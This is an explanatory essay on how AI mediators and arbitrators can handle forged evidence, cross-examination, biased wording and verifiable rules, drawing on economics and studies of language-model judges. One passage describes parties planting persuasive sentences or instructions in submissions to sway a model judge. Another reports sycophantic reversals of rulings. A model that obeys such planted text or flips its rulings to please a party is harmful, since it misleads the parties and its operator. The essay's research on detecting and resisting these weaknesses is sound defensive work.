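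Easy forgery weakens genuine evidence, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate by how much. Suppose half of all damage claims are true, and every true claimant has a photograph. If 10% of false claimants can fake one, a claim with a photograph is 91% likely to be true. If 80% can, the probability drops to 56%. Honest claimants still have to send a photograph, because a claim without one looks false, even though the photograph is now weak evidence.

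Companies have tried several defenses against forged documents. Some software reads the metadata stored with an image, but a forger can remove it by photographing the screen. Other software looks for patterns across documents, such as the same waiter and time on several receipts. A platform can also require a live picture taken inside its own app, or cameras that attach a signed record of where an image came from. Both methods help with future evidence but not with existing photographs. For the contractor's invoice, the most reliable check is probably to ask the supplier, because a forger would then have to falsify the supplier's records as well as his own.

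*Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) models a dispute between opposed parties who both know the truth but can misstate the evidence at a cost, which rises with the size of the lie. Suppose the parties report on a scale where positive numbers favour the contractor and negative numbers favour the homeowner. If the two sides are otherwise alike, the arbitrator does best to side with the party whose report is further from zero.

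Suppose winning is worth 100 to each side, and a lie of d points costs d². If the truth is +6 and the contractor reports it, the homeowner has to report below −6 to win. A lie that large would cost her at least 144, so both tell the truth. At +4, the lie she needs costs only about 64, so she will sometimes risk it, and he will sometimes exaggerate to protect himself. The dividing line is 5 points. If forgery tools cut the cost of every lie to a quarter, the line moves to 10 points, which doubles the range of cases in which the parties may use false evidence.

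This can reverse Shin's ranking of the two procedures, as Shin himself suspected. *Competition in Costly Talk* proves that whenever lying has a limited cost, an arbitrator that investigates well enough itself does better than one that relies on the parties. AI arbitrators therefore have more reason to consult suppliers, banks and building inspectors directly as fakes get cheaper to produce.

The possibility of forgery also changes how an arbitrator should read a missing reply. In the model in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009), parties can distort evidence at a cost, and the two sides never both testify. The side with very favourable evidence testifies, but neither side does if the evidence is close to what the arbitrator expected. Silence can therefore mean simply that testifying wasn't worth the expense.

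### How many questions to ask

In late 2025 a Chinese buyer of live crabs demanded a refund and sent the seller videos that appeared to show them dead. According to *Wired*, the seller, who had no forensic software, compared the videos and noticed that one showed two males and four females while another showed three of each, and that one crab had nine legs. The police detained the buyer for eight days.

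Cross-examination works the same way, through questions whose answers the questioner can check against evidence or other answers. "Did she ask for the change?" is not much use by itself, so it helps to add "Where were you standing?", "Who else was there?" and "When did you order the new tiles?" A contractor who has invented the conversation must then also invent answers that fit the homeowner's account, the supplier's records and one another.

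Suppose each question independently exposes a liar with probability c and trips up an honest witness with probability e. After k questions, the chance that a liar has been exposed at least once is 1 − (1 − c)^k, and the chance that an honest witness has been tripped up at least once is 1 − (1 − e)^k. The table uses c = 30%.

| Questions | Liars who slip | Honest witnesses who slip, e = 5% | Honest witnesses who slip, e = 1% |
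|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% | 18% |

If an arbitrator treats any contradiction as proof of lying, a failed examination becomes weaker evidence as the number of questions grows. If half of all witnesses lie and e is 5%, then 86% of witnesses who fail when asked one question are liars, but only 61% of those who fail at least one of twenty are. This is a particular danger with a program, which can easily ask two hundred questions.

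Counting the contradictions works far better. If the arbitrator asks twenty questions and disbelieves only witnesses who contradict the evidence at least four times, it catches 89% of liars and wrongly disbelieves fewer than 2% of honest witnesses. But this result depends heavily on e. If honest witnesses contradict the evidence on 15% of questions, an arbitrator using the same rule wrongly disbelieves 35% of them. To bring that down to about 2%, the arbitrator would have to require at least seven contradictions, and would then catch only 39% of liars.

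These figures also assume that a witness's errors are independent. Suppose one honest witness in ten has a terrible memory and trips on 30% of questions, like a liar, while the rest hardly ever do, so that the average is still 5%. The rule of four contradictions would then wrongly reject about 9% of honest witnesses, nearly all of them from the forgetful group. More questions won't help, because forgetful witnesses and liars trip at the same rate. Conversely, a well-rehearsed liar can pass as honest. It is therefore better to ask about things that an honest person could hardly forget, such as whether the old worktop was still in place, than about the exact date or the order in which people spoke.

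### Who should ask

An opponent has the strongest motive to find a lie, but also a motive to make an honest witness look like a liar. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) studies how these motives affect the accuracy of decisions.

In one model, a plaintiff with the burden of proof searches for evidence. There may be only a suggestive document, or there may also be a second one that settles the matter. A plaintiff who finds both can show the suggestive one, which helps her, and hide the decisive one. The defendant searches too, and can produce the hidden document if he finds it. If he doesn't, his lawyer can question the plaintiff to persuade the arbitrator that she is hiding something. Outright lies are impossible in the model, so the questions are an imperfect test for omission.

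The lawyer chooses how demanding to make the test. He wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible, so he makes it stricter for everyone until a failure is only just enough for the arbitrator to rule against her. In the researchers' main example, 85% of plaintiffs who hid something fail, but so do 44% of those who hid nothing. Their figures imply that the chance that a plaintiff has hidden something is about 17% before the questions and only 29% after she fails, so most of the plaintiffs who fail, and therefore lose, hid nothing.

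By itself, this would only replace mistakes in the plaintiff's favour with mistakes in the defendant's. The overall damage comes from both parties searching less for evidence. The plaintiff searches less because she is less likely to win with what she finds, and the defendant because he can rely on his lawyer's questions.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
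|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 86% | 50% | – | 76.8% |
| Opponent's questions only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 73.7% |
| Opponent's questions, then the plaintiff's own lawyer's | 84% | 41% | 5% | 77.4% |

The last row adds redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks the follow-up questions that the opponent avoided. The opponent then has to choose a test whose result will still hold after those questions. About two-thirds of the plaintiffs who fail the test had hidden something.

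The improvement over asking no questions is only 0.6 percentage points, and an arbitrator who could see all the evidence would be right only 85% of the time. With another kind of test, which suggests concealment more easily than openness, even the full procedure did slightly worse than asking no questions. The model therefore counts clearly against one-sided questioning but only weakly supports cross-examination in general.

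Fluet and Lanzi also show that a neutral examiner with access to the same questions would do as well as the two lawyers together. An AI arbitrator could take this role by collecting questions from both parties and choosing the ones most likely to separate honest people from dishonest ones. Reformers proposed a human version for sexual-assault hearings at American universities, in which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner.

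### Keeping the evidence back

Questioners can raise c without raising e by asking for a party's account before they reveal what they know. Suppose the arbitrator has an email in which the homeowner asks for stone worktops. If it shows her the email first, she can invent an explanation for it, such as that she was only asking about prices. If it first asks what she discussed with the contractor, and whether she ever mentioned stone, a liar is likely to deny raising it. An honest person has no reason to avoid the subject and will usually mention the email.

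The psychologist Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this technique, the strategic use of evidence, with 82 Swedish police trainees in 2006. Each trainee interviewed a student who had or hadn't taken a wallet in a staged theft. Those who had learned the technique judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. A later meta-analysis by Hartwig's group found that liars contradict the evidence more than honest people do, and that the gap is wider when interviewers use the technique. Much of this research comes from a few laboratories, and the suspects were mostly students with little to lose and no lawyer.

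In arbitration, both sides normally see the documents before they give their full accounts, so the documents no longer surprise them. An AI arbitrator could still take a short statement from each party before the exchange. In private mediation sessions, the technique can conflict with confidentiality, because the homeowner could infer from a pointed question about stone worktops what the contractor has handed over. It also conflicts with the advice to announce which way the case is going, unless the AI takes the accounts first, then turns to the documents, and then warns the parties about what is still missing.

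Judging honesty from the answers alone is much less promising. In 2025 David Markowitz and Timothy Levine reported a large set of experiments in which AI personas judged recorded statements. In an interrogation setting, the AI recognised 86% of lies but only about 20% of truthful answers. In the model above, c was 86% and e was about 80%, so a verdict of "lying" gave almost no evidence that the person had lied. Newer AI systems may do better, but an arbitrator has little reason to rely on an impression when it could check an answer against a delivery note.

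### When to ask for more

Some facts change during a dispute. The damp under the kitchen floor may spread or dry out, and the contractor can take a reading whenever he likes. If the arbitrator asks for one reading and accepts voluntary updates afterwards, the contractor can measure every week and send in only the dry results. When no reading arrives for a week, the arbitrator can't tell whether he didn't take one or withheld a bad one.

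Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, analyse this problem in a two-period model with costly but accurate tests and a final decision. If the person reporting had no bias, the schedule of requests wouldn't need to depend on earlier results. A biased person would exploit such a schedule, so the best policy tends to be to request fresh evidence when the last report favoured him. The arbitrator should therefore ask for another reading after a dry one, but doesn't have to after a wet one.

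When testing costs a party nothing, the arbitrator must also ignore any result the party volunteers in a period when the arbitrator did not request a test. Rewarding good voluntary results would reward the party for hiding bad ones.

The motivating example is the American system for allocating livers. The sickest patients have the highest priority, and transplant centres must update their scores every seven days. Deadlines for less urgent groups range from a month to a year. Centres may update earlier, and they promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority but hold back changes that lower it until the deadline. The model has only one reporting party, but in the kitchen dispute, if the homeowner has access to the floor, she could take her own readings and send in the wet ones, so the arbitrator could ask less often.

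### Claims that are only partly checkable

Most accounts mix verifiable facts with unverifiable impressions. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses a game called MIXTALK to test how language models handle this mixture. One model, the sender, knows 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and describes them in a message. Half of the attributes are checkable. The receiver can make between two and eight checks, then has to estimate every attribute. Each explicit claim reduces the sender's payoff, and the sender receives a heavy penalty if a conclusive check shows that a claim is false.

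Five models played both sender and receiver against one another. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models good at one role are mostly bad at the other. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best senders but a poor receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was the best receiver but a weak sender. The pattern rests on four models, since the fifth, GPT-4.1 mini, was bad at both. Still, an operator who wants a mediator that resists persuasion shouldn't choose a model because it argues well.

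To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers changed the rules for one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. With no checks and no cost for making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped inventing things but left out whatever was unfavourable. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate under these rules.

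A receiver that follows the unravelling argument would assign a low value to whatever the sender leaves out. In the larger games, senders omitted at least half of what mattered to them, yet Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini filled the gaps with roughly average values. Assuming average values was partly justified, because claims cost money and an honest sender might skip a few. But a party facing such a mediator would lose little by leaving an awkward email out of the file. Because the model may not apply the burden of proof on its own, the program may need to make it an explicit rule, with a stated consequence for each missing document.

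Receivers also disbelieved some true claims. The true claims that GPT-5 mini disbelieved made up 22% of the total by importance, the highest share among the five receivers. Its caution probably protected it from some lies but harmed honest senders.

It was easier to improve how the checks were used. The researchers gave Grok a short summary of how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, along with a cap on spending. In the larger games, this cut its checking costs by 19% and raised its overall score by 6% without any retraining. An arbitration platform with a few thousand closed cases could compile a similar summary, but would have to update it as parties adapted.

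### Debate between AI agents

If each side has an AI agent, the agents could cross-examine each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. They reasoned that a false argument has to contain a false step, and that an opponent who can find it will point it out, so the judge only has to check that step. In the question-counting model above, the opponent asks the one question most likely to expose the lie instead of twenty random ones.

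The theory assumes that both debaters play well, that the judge can assess the disputed step correctly, and that lying is harder than exposing a lie. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which a dishonest debater built an argument so long and tangled that the honest one couldn't find the error, despite knowing the argument was wrong.

Experiments have been fairly encouraging where the debaters can quote something that the judge can't read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had pairs of language models argue over questions about a story, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. The judges saw only the debate, with each quotation that appeared in the story marked as genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker models acting as judges did so 76% of the time,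 compared with 48%. Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges with a debate did better than judges answering alone mainly when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked.

That is close to the kitchen dispute when both sides hold the same file, and the marked quotations served as hard evidence that neither debater could forge. But both debaters had also read the whole story, whereas the homeowner's agent has not seen the contractor's books. If the contractor's agent claims that the change cost 45 units, the homeowner's agent can object that the figure looks high for the work, but it can't identify the false step, and the arbitrator will still need the invoice or a surveyor.

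## What changes when the mediator is a language model

The theorems about honest reporting assume that the mediator follows a fixed rule, that the parties know this rule before they report, and that the mediator applies it without mistakes or favouritism. A short program that compares two fallbacks with a posted split of 55 and 45 can meet all these conditions, but a language model that reads the contractor's and the homeowner's accounts and proposes a settlement may not meet any of them.

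A language model mediator follows a rule in a mathematical sense, because the same two accounts should always lead to the same settlement if the operator freezes the model, its instructions and its random numbers. But nobody can write that rule down, so nobody can prove that honesty is a party's best choice under it.

In practice the rule also changes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put hard legal questions to leading models of the time, with randomness turned down as far as the settings allowed. The same model sometimes named opposite winners when asked the same question again. Companies also withdraw models. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had to switch to a newer version of Google's Gemini partway through their experiments because the old one was no longer available.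 A platform that rents its model could have to make the same switch between the day the parties sign up and the day it decides.

### How wording moves the outcome

Two honest accounts of the same facts should lead to the same settlement. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested this with American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education levels and social classes, with instructions to keep every fact. Each model then decided, from its own rewrites, whether the company should pay. Decisions on payment differed between two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% of the time with GPT-5-mini. Strengthening or weakening the facts had an effect at least 49 times as large as the biggest average gap between these groups of writers.

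Those percentages understate what a strategic party could gain. GPT-5-mini awarded money for 11.4% of all versions, but its decision varied across the 36 versions of 22.9% of complaints. Someone who could test all 36 and file the best one would get money for at least 22.9% of complaints, about twice the average. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure would rise from 8.6% to at least 14.6%. A few rewrites altered a material fact, but discarding the suspect ones hardly reduced how often GPT-4o-mini's decisions varied between versions.

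Newer language models are less prone to some of the weaknesses of older ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked 15 judges which of two answers was better. After allowing for chance, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of the verdicts of language models from 2026, compared with 37% and 21% for two models from 2024. The newer models also marked padded answers down. Emotional tone still swayed them, though, and it had a large effect on typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. When the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, sad, fearful or cheerful, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone might not explain the whole drop.

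The homeowner might therefore lose by sounding as angry as she is. But in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), emotional statements sometimes helped defendants with simulated jurors and sometimes hurt them.

A preference for confident wording creates a more direct incentive to misreport. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), models that reviewed scientific papers favoured confidently worded versions 1.3 to 7 times as often as hesitant ones. If a mediator has the same preference, a contractor who is 80% sure that the homeowner asked for the change does better by claiming to be certain.

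The advocate's skill also affects the decision. Suttle and Lillis had four models write arguments for each side of 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, then asked 20 model set-ups to decide. The advocates were assigned sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored their skill. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Wins for the stronger advocate in the most unequal pairing | Verdicts that changed when the sides swapped order | Rulings reversed after one side argued against them |
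|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano looks hardest to persuade in the first column only because its decisions were so erratic. Some influence on the better judges is desirable, since a mediator ought to respond to a good argument. But a party with a good case and a poor advocate has reason to worry about every judge tested.

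The last column matters for private sessions, in which a mediator hears one side at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 11% of its decisions when it received the facts with an argument for the other side, but 55% when the same conversation also contained its earlier ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A party could exploit this tendency by asking for a private session after every unfavourable proposal. The mediator could avoid this by starting a new conversation with both parties' accounts each time.

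Reading the accounts side by side may also help expose manipulation that contains no false statement. In *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 gave the more manipulative answer the worse score in 89% of comparisons when it read each answer alone, and in 95% when it also had a more honest version of each answer for reference. The researchers produced the more honest versions by adjusting the internal workings of the model that wrote the answers. A mediator can't produce a more honest version of a homeowner's account this way, but it could use the contractor's account as a rough substitute.

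Parties can also write text meant to sway the model itself. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had language models grade wrong mathematics answers that included persuasive sentences, such as a suggestion that the grader had approved similar work before. All 14 models were susceptible, and warning them helped only partly. Those models are now old. Parties can take the same approach further by planting instructions in a document for the mediator to obey. A mediator should treat everything the parties submit as evidence and take instructions only from its operator, but developers have not found a defence that always enforces this separation.

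### Human faults and partial repairs

Human decision-makers share many of these weaknesses. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an experiment in which lawyers and laypeople drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the laypeople's claims lower overall. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports a finding that favourable decisions fell by 6.55% when the temperature rose by 10°F. People also disagree about which arguments are persuasive. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to choose the more persuasive argument in each of 180 pairs. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

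Neither human nor model judges always do better. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) rated spoken conversations and found that longer responses had an advantage of 12.9% with human judges and 17.3% with models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a wider gap between people and models for formatting. In a sample of only 30 pairs, two people preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content 57% of the time, while four of five models preferred it 73–97% of the time.

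An operator might try to remove differences in style by having a model rewrite every account in the same plain prose. Priest found that this cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education levels and between social classes by roughly 90%. But it reversed two gaps in a decision model called Jev, so the styles that had done better now did worse. Decisions about individual complaints remained about as unstable as before, probably because the rewrite's wording is also arbitrary.

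Polling several models helps less when their errors are correlated. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict will be right 90% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives about 82%.

### Letting the model read and a formula decide

In a more promising design, the model only turns the accounts into a list of claims, and a published formula determines the outcome. In the kitchen dispute, the list might record that the contractor claims 45 units, that his invoice shows 30, and that he and the homeowner disagree about whether she asked for the change. Each entry would quote the sentence it came from, and both parties could correct it. The formula might award the invoiced cost if the homeowner confirms the request or a dated message proves it,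 and nothing otherwise.

Parts of this design already exist. *DRAssist* (2025) puts insurance and domain-name disputes into a standard structure of agreed facts, disagreements and arguments, but a language model still decides them. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) limits the model to judging whether the medical records support a billed item, and gives it no other information about the case. Fixed rules check whether the doctor has billed the item too often or combined it with an incompatible one. If the records are inadequate, the system reports this as a separate outcome, so the model doesn't have to pick the more plausible story. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a model also drafts the rules by translating legislation into code, with a citation for each condition, and a logic program applies them.

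When the model only fills in entries and a formula computes the award, the contractor can't turn an invoice for 30 into an award of 45 by writing well. The parties can repeat the calculation by hand, and a designer can analyse the formula with the usual theorems. Posted splits, fines and random audits all fit this form. This division of work also limits what a planted instruction can do, because the model can only fill in entries that the other side will read.

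The design ignores any fact that has no entry on the list. For example, the homeowner may have accepted the change only because the contractor wrongly told her that building rules required it. The designer can add entries for such facts, but each one gives the parties something else to misreport.

A language model still has to make judgment calls. If the homeowner said "do whatever you think best", the model has to decide whether this counts as asking for the change, and the wording of the two accounts may influence its decision. Suppose clever wording raises the chance of a "yes" by five percentage points, and a "yes" is worth 30 units to the contractor. The wording then gains him 1.5 units on average, enough to make lying the better choice under a rule that favors honesty by only one unit. The best rule for confidential mediation leaves a weak party indifferent between honesty and lying,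 so even a tiny gain from wording would make lying the better choice. Designers who use a language model to read reports should therefore choose rules that favor honesty by some margin, even if those rules settle fewer disputes.

These faults matter less when the mediator only makes proposals. A party that gets a bad proposal can refuse it and keep its fallback, so free discussion with a model may be worth the risk. An arbitrator's mistakes bind both sides, which makes the case for a formula much stronger.

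### Proving what the program did

Even a good formula helps little if the operator can secretly depart from it. Suppose a mediator promises to split the difference between fallbacks that each side reports in confidence. The contractor reports 45 and the homeowner 35, so he should get 55. An operator who wants to help the homeowner can enter her report as 45, and the formula then gives him 50. He never sees her report, so he can't detect the change. With a posted split, he knows he will get either 55 or no deal, and the operator can cheat him only by falsely announcing that the homeowner refused.

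In 2020, Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li analysed this problem for auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding honestly is safe only if the auctioneer doesn't invent a second bid just below the winner's. They showed that an auction can't combine a single round of sealed bids, strategy-proofness and an auctioneer with no profitable way to cheat undetected.

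Computer scientists have several tools that could replace trust in the operator:

- **Fingerprints.** Before anyone reports, the operator publishes a short code computed from the program and its instructions. Any later change to either would produce a different code. This proves which program the operator promised to run, but not which one it ran.
- **Sealed hardware.** Some processors keep data encrypted while they work on it and sign a statement of which program they loaded. The parties can check that statement against the fingerprint before they send anything.
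- **Public logs.** Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, combines sealed hardware with a public record of approved software. An iPhone sends data only to servers that prove they run software on that record.
- **Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular program produced a result from particular inputs without revealing the inputs. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues produced such a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

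Sealed hardware is vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers showed that such a person could extract the server's secret keys with less than $1,000 of equipment. The operator is the person most likely to have that access, so an independent company should host the machine.

Proofs take far less computation for a formula than for a large language model, which is another reason to separate the two. Danish farmers used a related technique in 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. They didn't want Danisco, the only company that bought their beets, to learn from their bids how productive their farms were. Danisco, the growers' association and a research group each ran a server that held an encrypted share of every bid. Together the servers calculated the market price, and no organisation could read the bids by itself. A contractor and a homeowner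 could report their fallbacks to a posted split in much the same way.

Full transparency can do harm if the rule relies on secrecy. The best confidential rule sometimes recommends a 50–50 split by lottery, so that a strong party can't tell whether its opponent is weak. Suppose the mediator draws a number between 0 and 1 and recommends 50–50 if the number is below 0.375 when only one side is strong, or below 0.5 when both are. If a log shows a draw of 0.2, a strong contractor learns that he would have received this offer against either kind of opponent. Court is then worth 52.5 to him, so he refuses the 50. A proof that the draw was fair must therefore keep the number hidden.

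None of these tools shows that the program itself is fair. An insurer that runs its own AI mediator could try 20 models, choose the one that awarded the least, and still prove that it had used the published model and instructions. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) raises the related concern that companies developing the models may also be litigants and could influence the training data.

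Human arbitration has had similar scandals. In 2009, Minnesota's attorney general accused the National Arbitration Forum, which handled huge numbers of credit-card cases, of hiding its financial ties to debt collectors. The Forum stopped taking consumer cases within days. Programs are easier to check for bias than human arbitrators, because an independent tester can give a program the same disputes with the parties' roles reversed and count how often each side wins. Both parties should have a say in choosing the model, and the operator's fee should not depend on who chose the platform.

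### Explaining why honesty is safe

Even under a rule that the operator can't break, people may misreport because they don't see why honesty is safe. In Hoshino and colleagues' comparison, only about 55% of people submitted honest rankings under a procedure that never rewards lying. People make such mistakes even when the stakes are high, as Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found among applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Applicants ranked places with and without a scholarship separately, and about a fifth ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, or left out the option with the scholarship. They had nothing to gain by this, but may have believed that asking for less would improve their chances.

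Strategy-proof rules can differ in how honestly people respond to them. *Secure Implementation Experiments* compared two such rules and found clear differences in how often participants chose the strategy that was always best. One rule had only the honest equilibrium, while the other also had many equilibria in which some people misreport at no loss to themselves.

In 2017, Li proposed a stricter standard: a rule is obviously strategy-proof if the worst outcome that can follow from honesty is at least as good as the best that can follow from a lie. In his experiment, people picked prizes in order of priority. About a third of games ended differently than they would have under honest reports when people submitted full rankings in advance, compared with fewer than a tenth when they chose in turn from what was left.

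The posted split passes this test. A contractor with a fallback of 45 who accepts 55 gets either 55 or 45, and one who refuses gets 45. Constrained shortlisting, which trades the payment against the repair date, doesn't pass. A contractor who honestly says he would take 45 may still get no deal, while claiming 55 could get him a good one. Honesty is still his best choice whatever the homeowner's limit is, but he has to work through the cases to see that.

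Whether people report honestly depends on how the rule is explained as well as on the rule itself. Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov used a strategy-proof procedure to assign essay topics to economics students. Students were more honest when the instructions said that honesty was in their interest, and less honest when the instructions described how the procedure worked. Yannai Gonczarowski and colleagues found in 2024 that many people could learn to calculate a procedure's outcomes without understanding that lying couldn't help them.

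A different description, called a menu description, worked better. Each person learns that the others' reports determine which options are available to them, and that their own report only selects the best of these. For constrained shortlisting, an AI mediator could tell the contractor: "Her answer decides which packages you can get. If you tell me your true limit, you will get the one you like best." The average effect on behaviour was small, but participants who understood the property well reported honestly at very high rates.

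A language model may explain the rule better than a leaflet or a hurried human mediator. It can answer questions, let a party try out lies in practice rounds, and check whether the party has understood. But it must describe the rule correctly, and a party who doubts the operator has no reason to believe the assurance. The operator should therefore fix the wording of the key sentences in advance and let the model elaborate only around them.

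### The advantage of practice

A homeowner may go to mediation only once, while an insurer or a large building firm goes hundreds of times. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that such repeat players do better in court partly because they can learn from each case and plan for the next. A language model may widen this advantage, because a lesson from one case applies to every later case that the same model mediates. Human mediators differ, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next.

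Models have particular preferences that parties could learn. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred longer answers in Soumik's tests, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, Qwen models favoured the advocate who made more arguments, and Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

Learning from real disputes is slow if the effects are small. Suppose one style of writing wins 50% of cases and another wins 55%. A firm would need to try each style in about 1,560 disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the second style won 70%, the firm would need about 90 disputes for each. But a firm that can buy access to the same model, or use a simulator like the American Arbitration Association's, can run thousands of trials in an afternoon.

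The operator could hide the model's identity, change models often and limit practice runs. Concealment may work for a while, as in the experiment on correcting exaggerated requests, where participants knew little about the correction and didn't exploit it. But hiding the model conflicts with proving which one decided the case, and frequent users can still learn from their results. A strategy-proof formula can be published without this conflict, because even a contractor who has studied it for years can't do better than report honestly, so practice helps only with the part of the case that the model reads.

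An operator that lets a model judge the whole story could instead give both sides the same simulator and drafting help. A homeowner who uses a commercial AI agent could also benefit from what its developer has learned from other people's disputes. Such help would narrow the gap between the parties, but the mediator would then have to choose between two accounts, both tuned to persuade it.

Human arbitration doesn't remove the advantage either. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined roughly 9,000 disputes between American investors and their brokers, in which both sides help choose the arbitrators from a random list. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 40% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones, apparently because the firms knew the arbitrators' records and the investors didn't.
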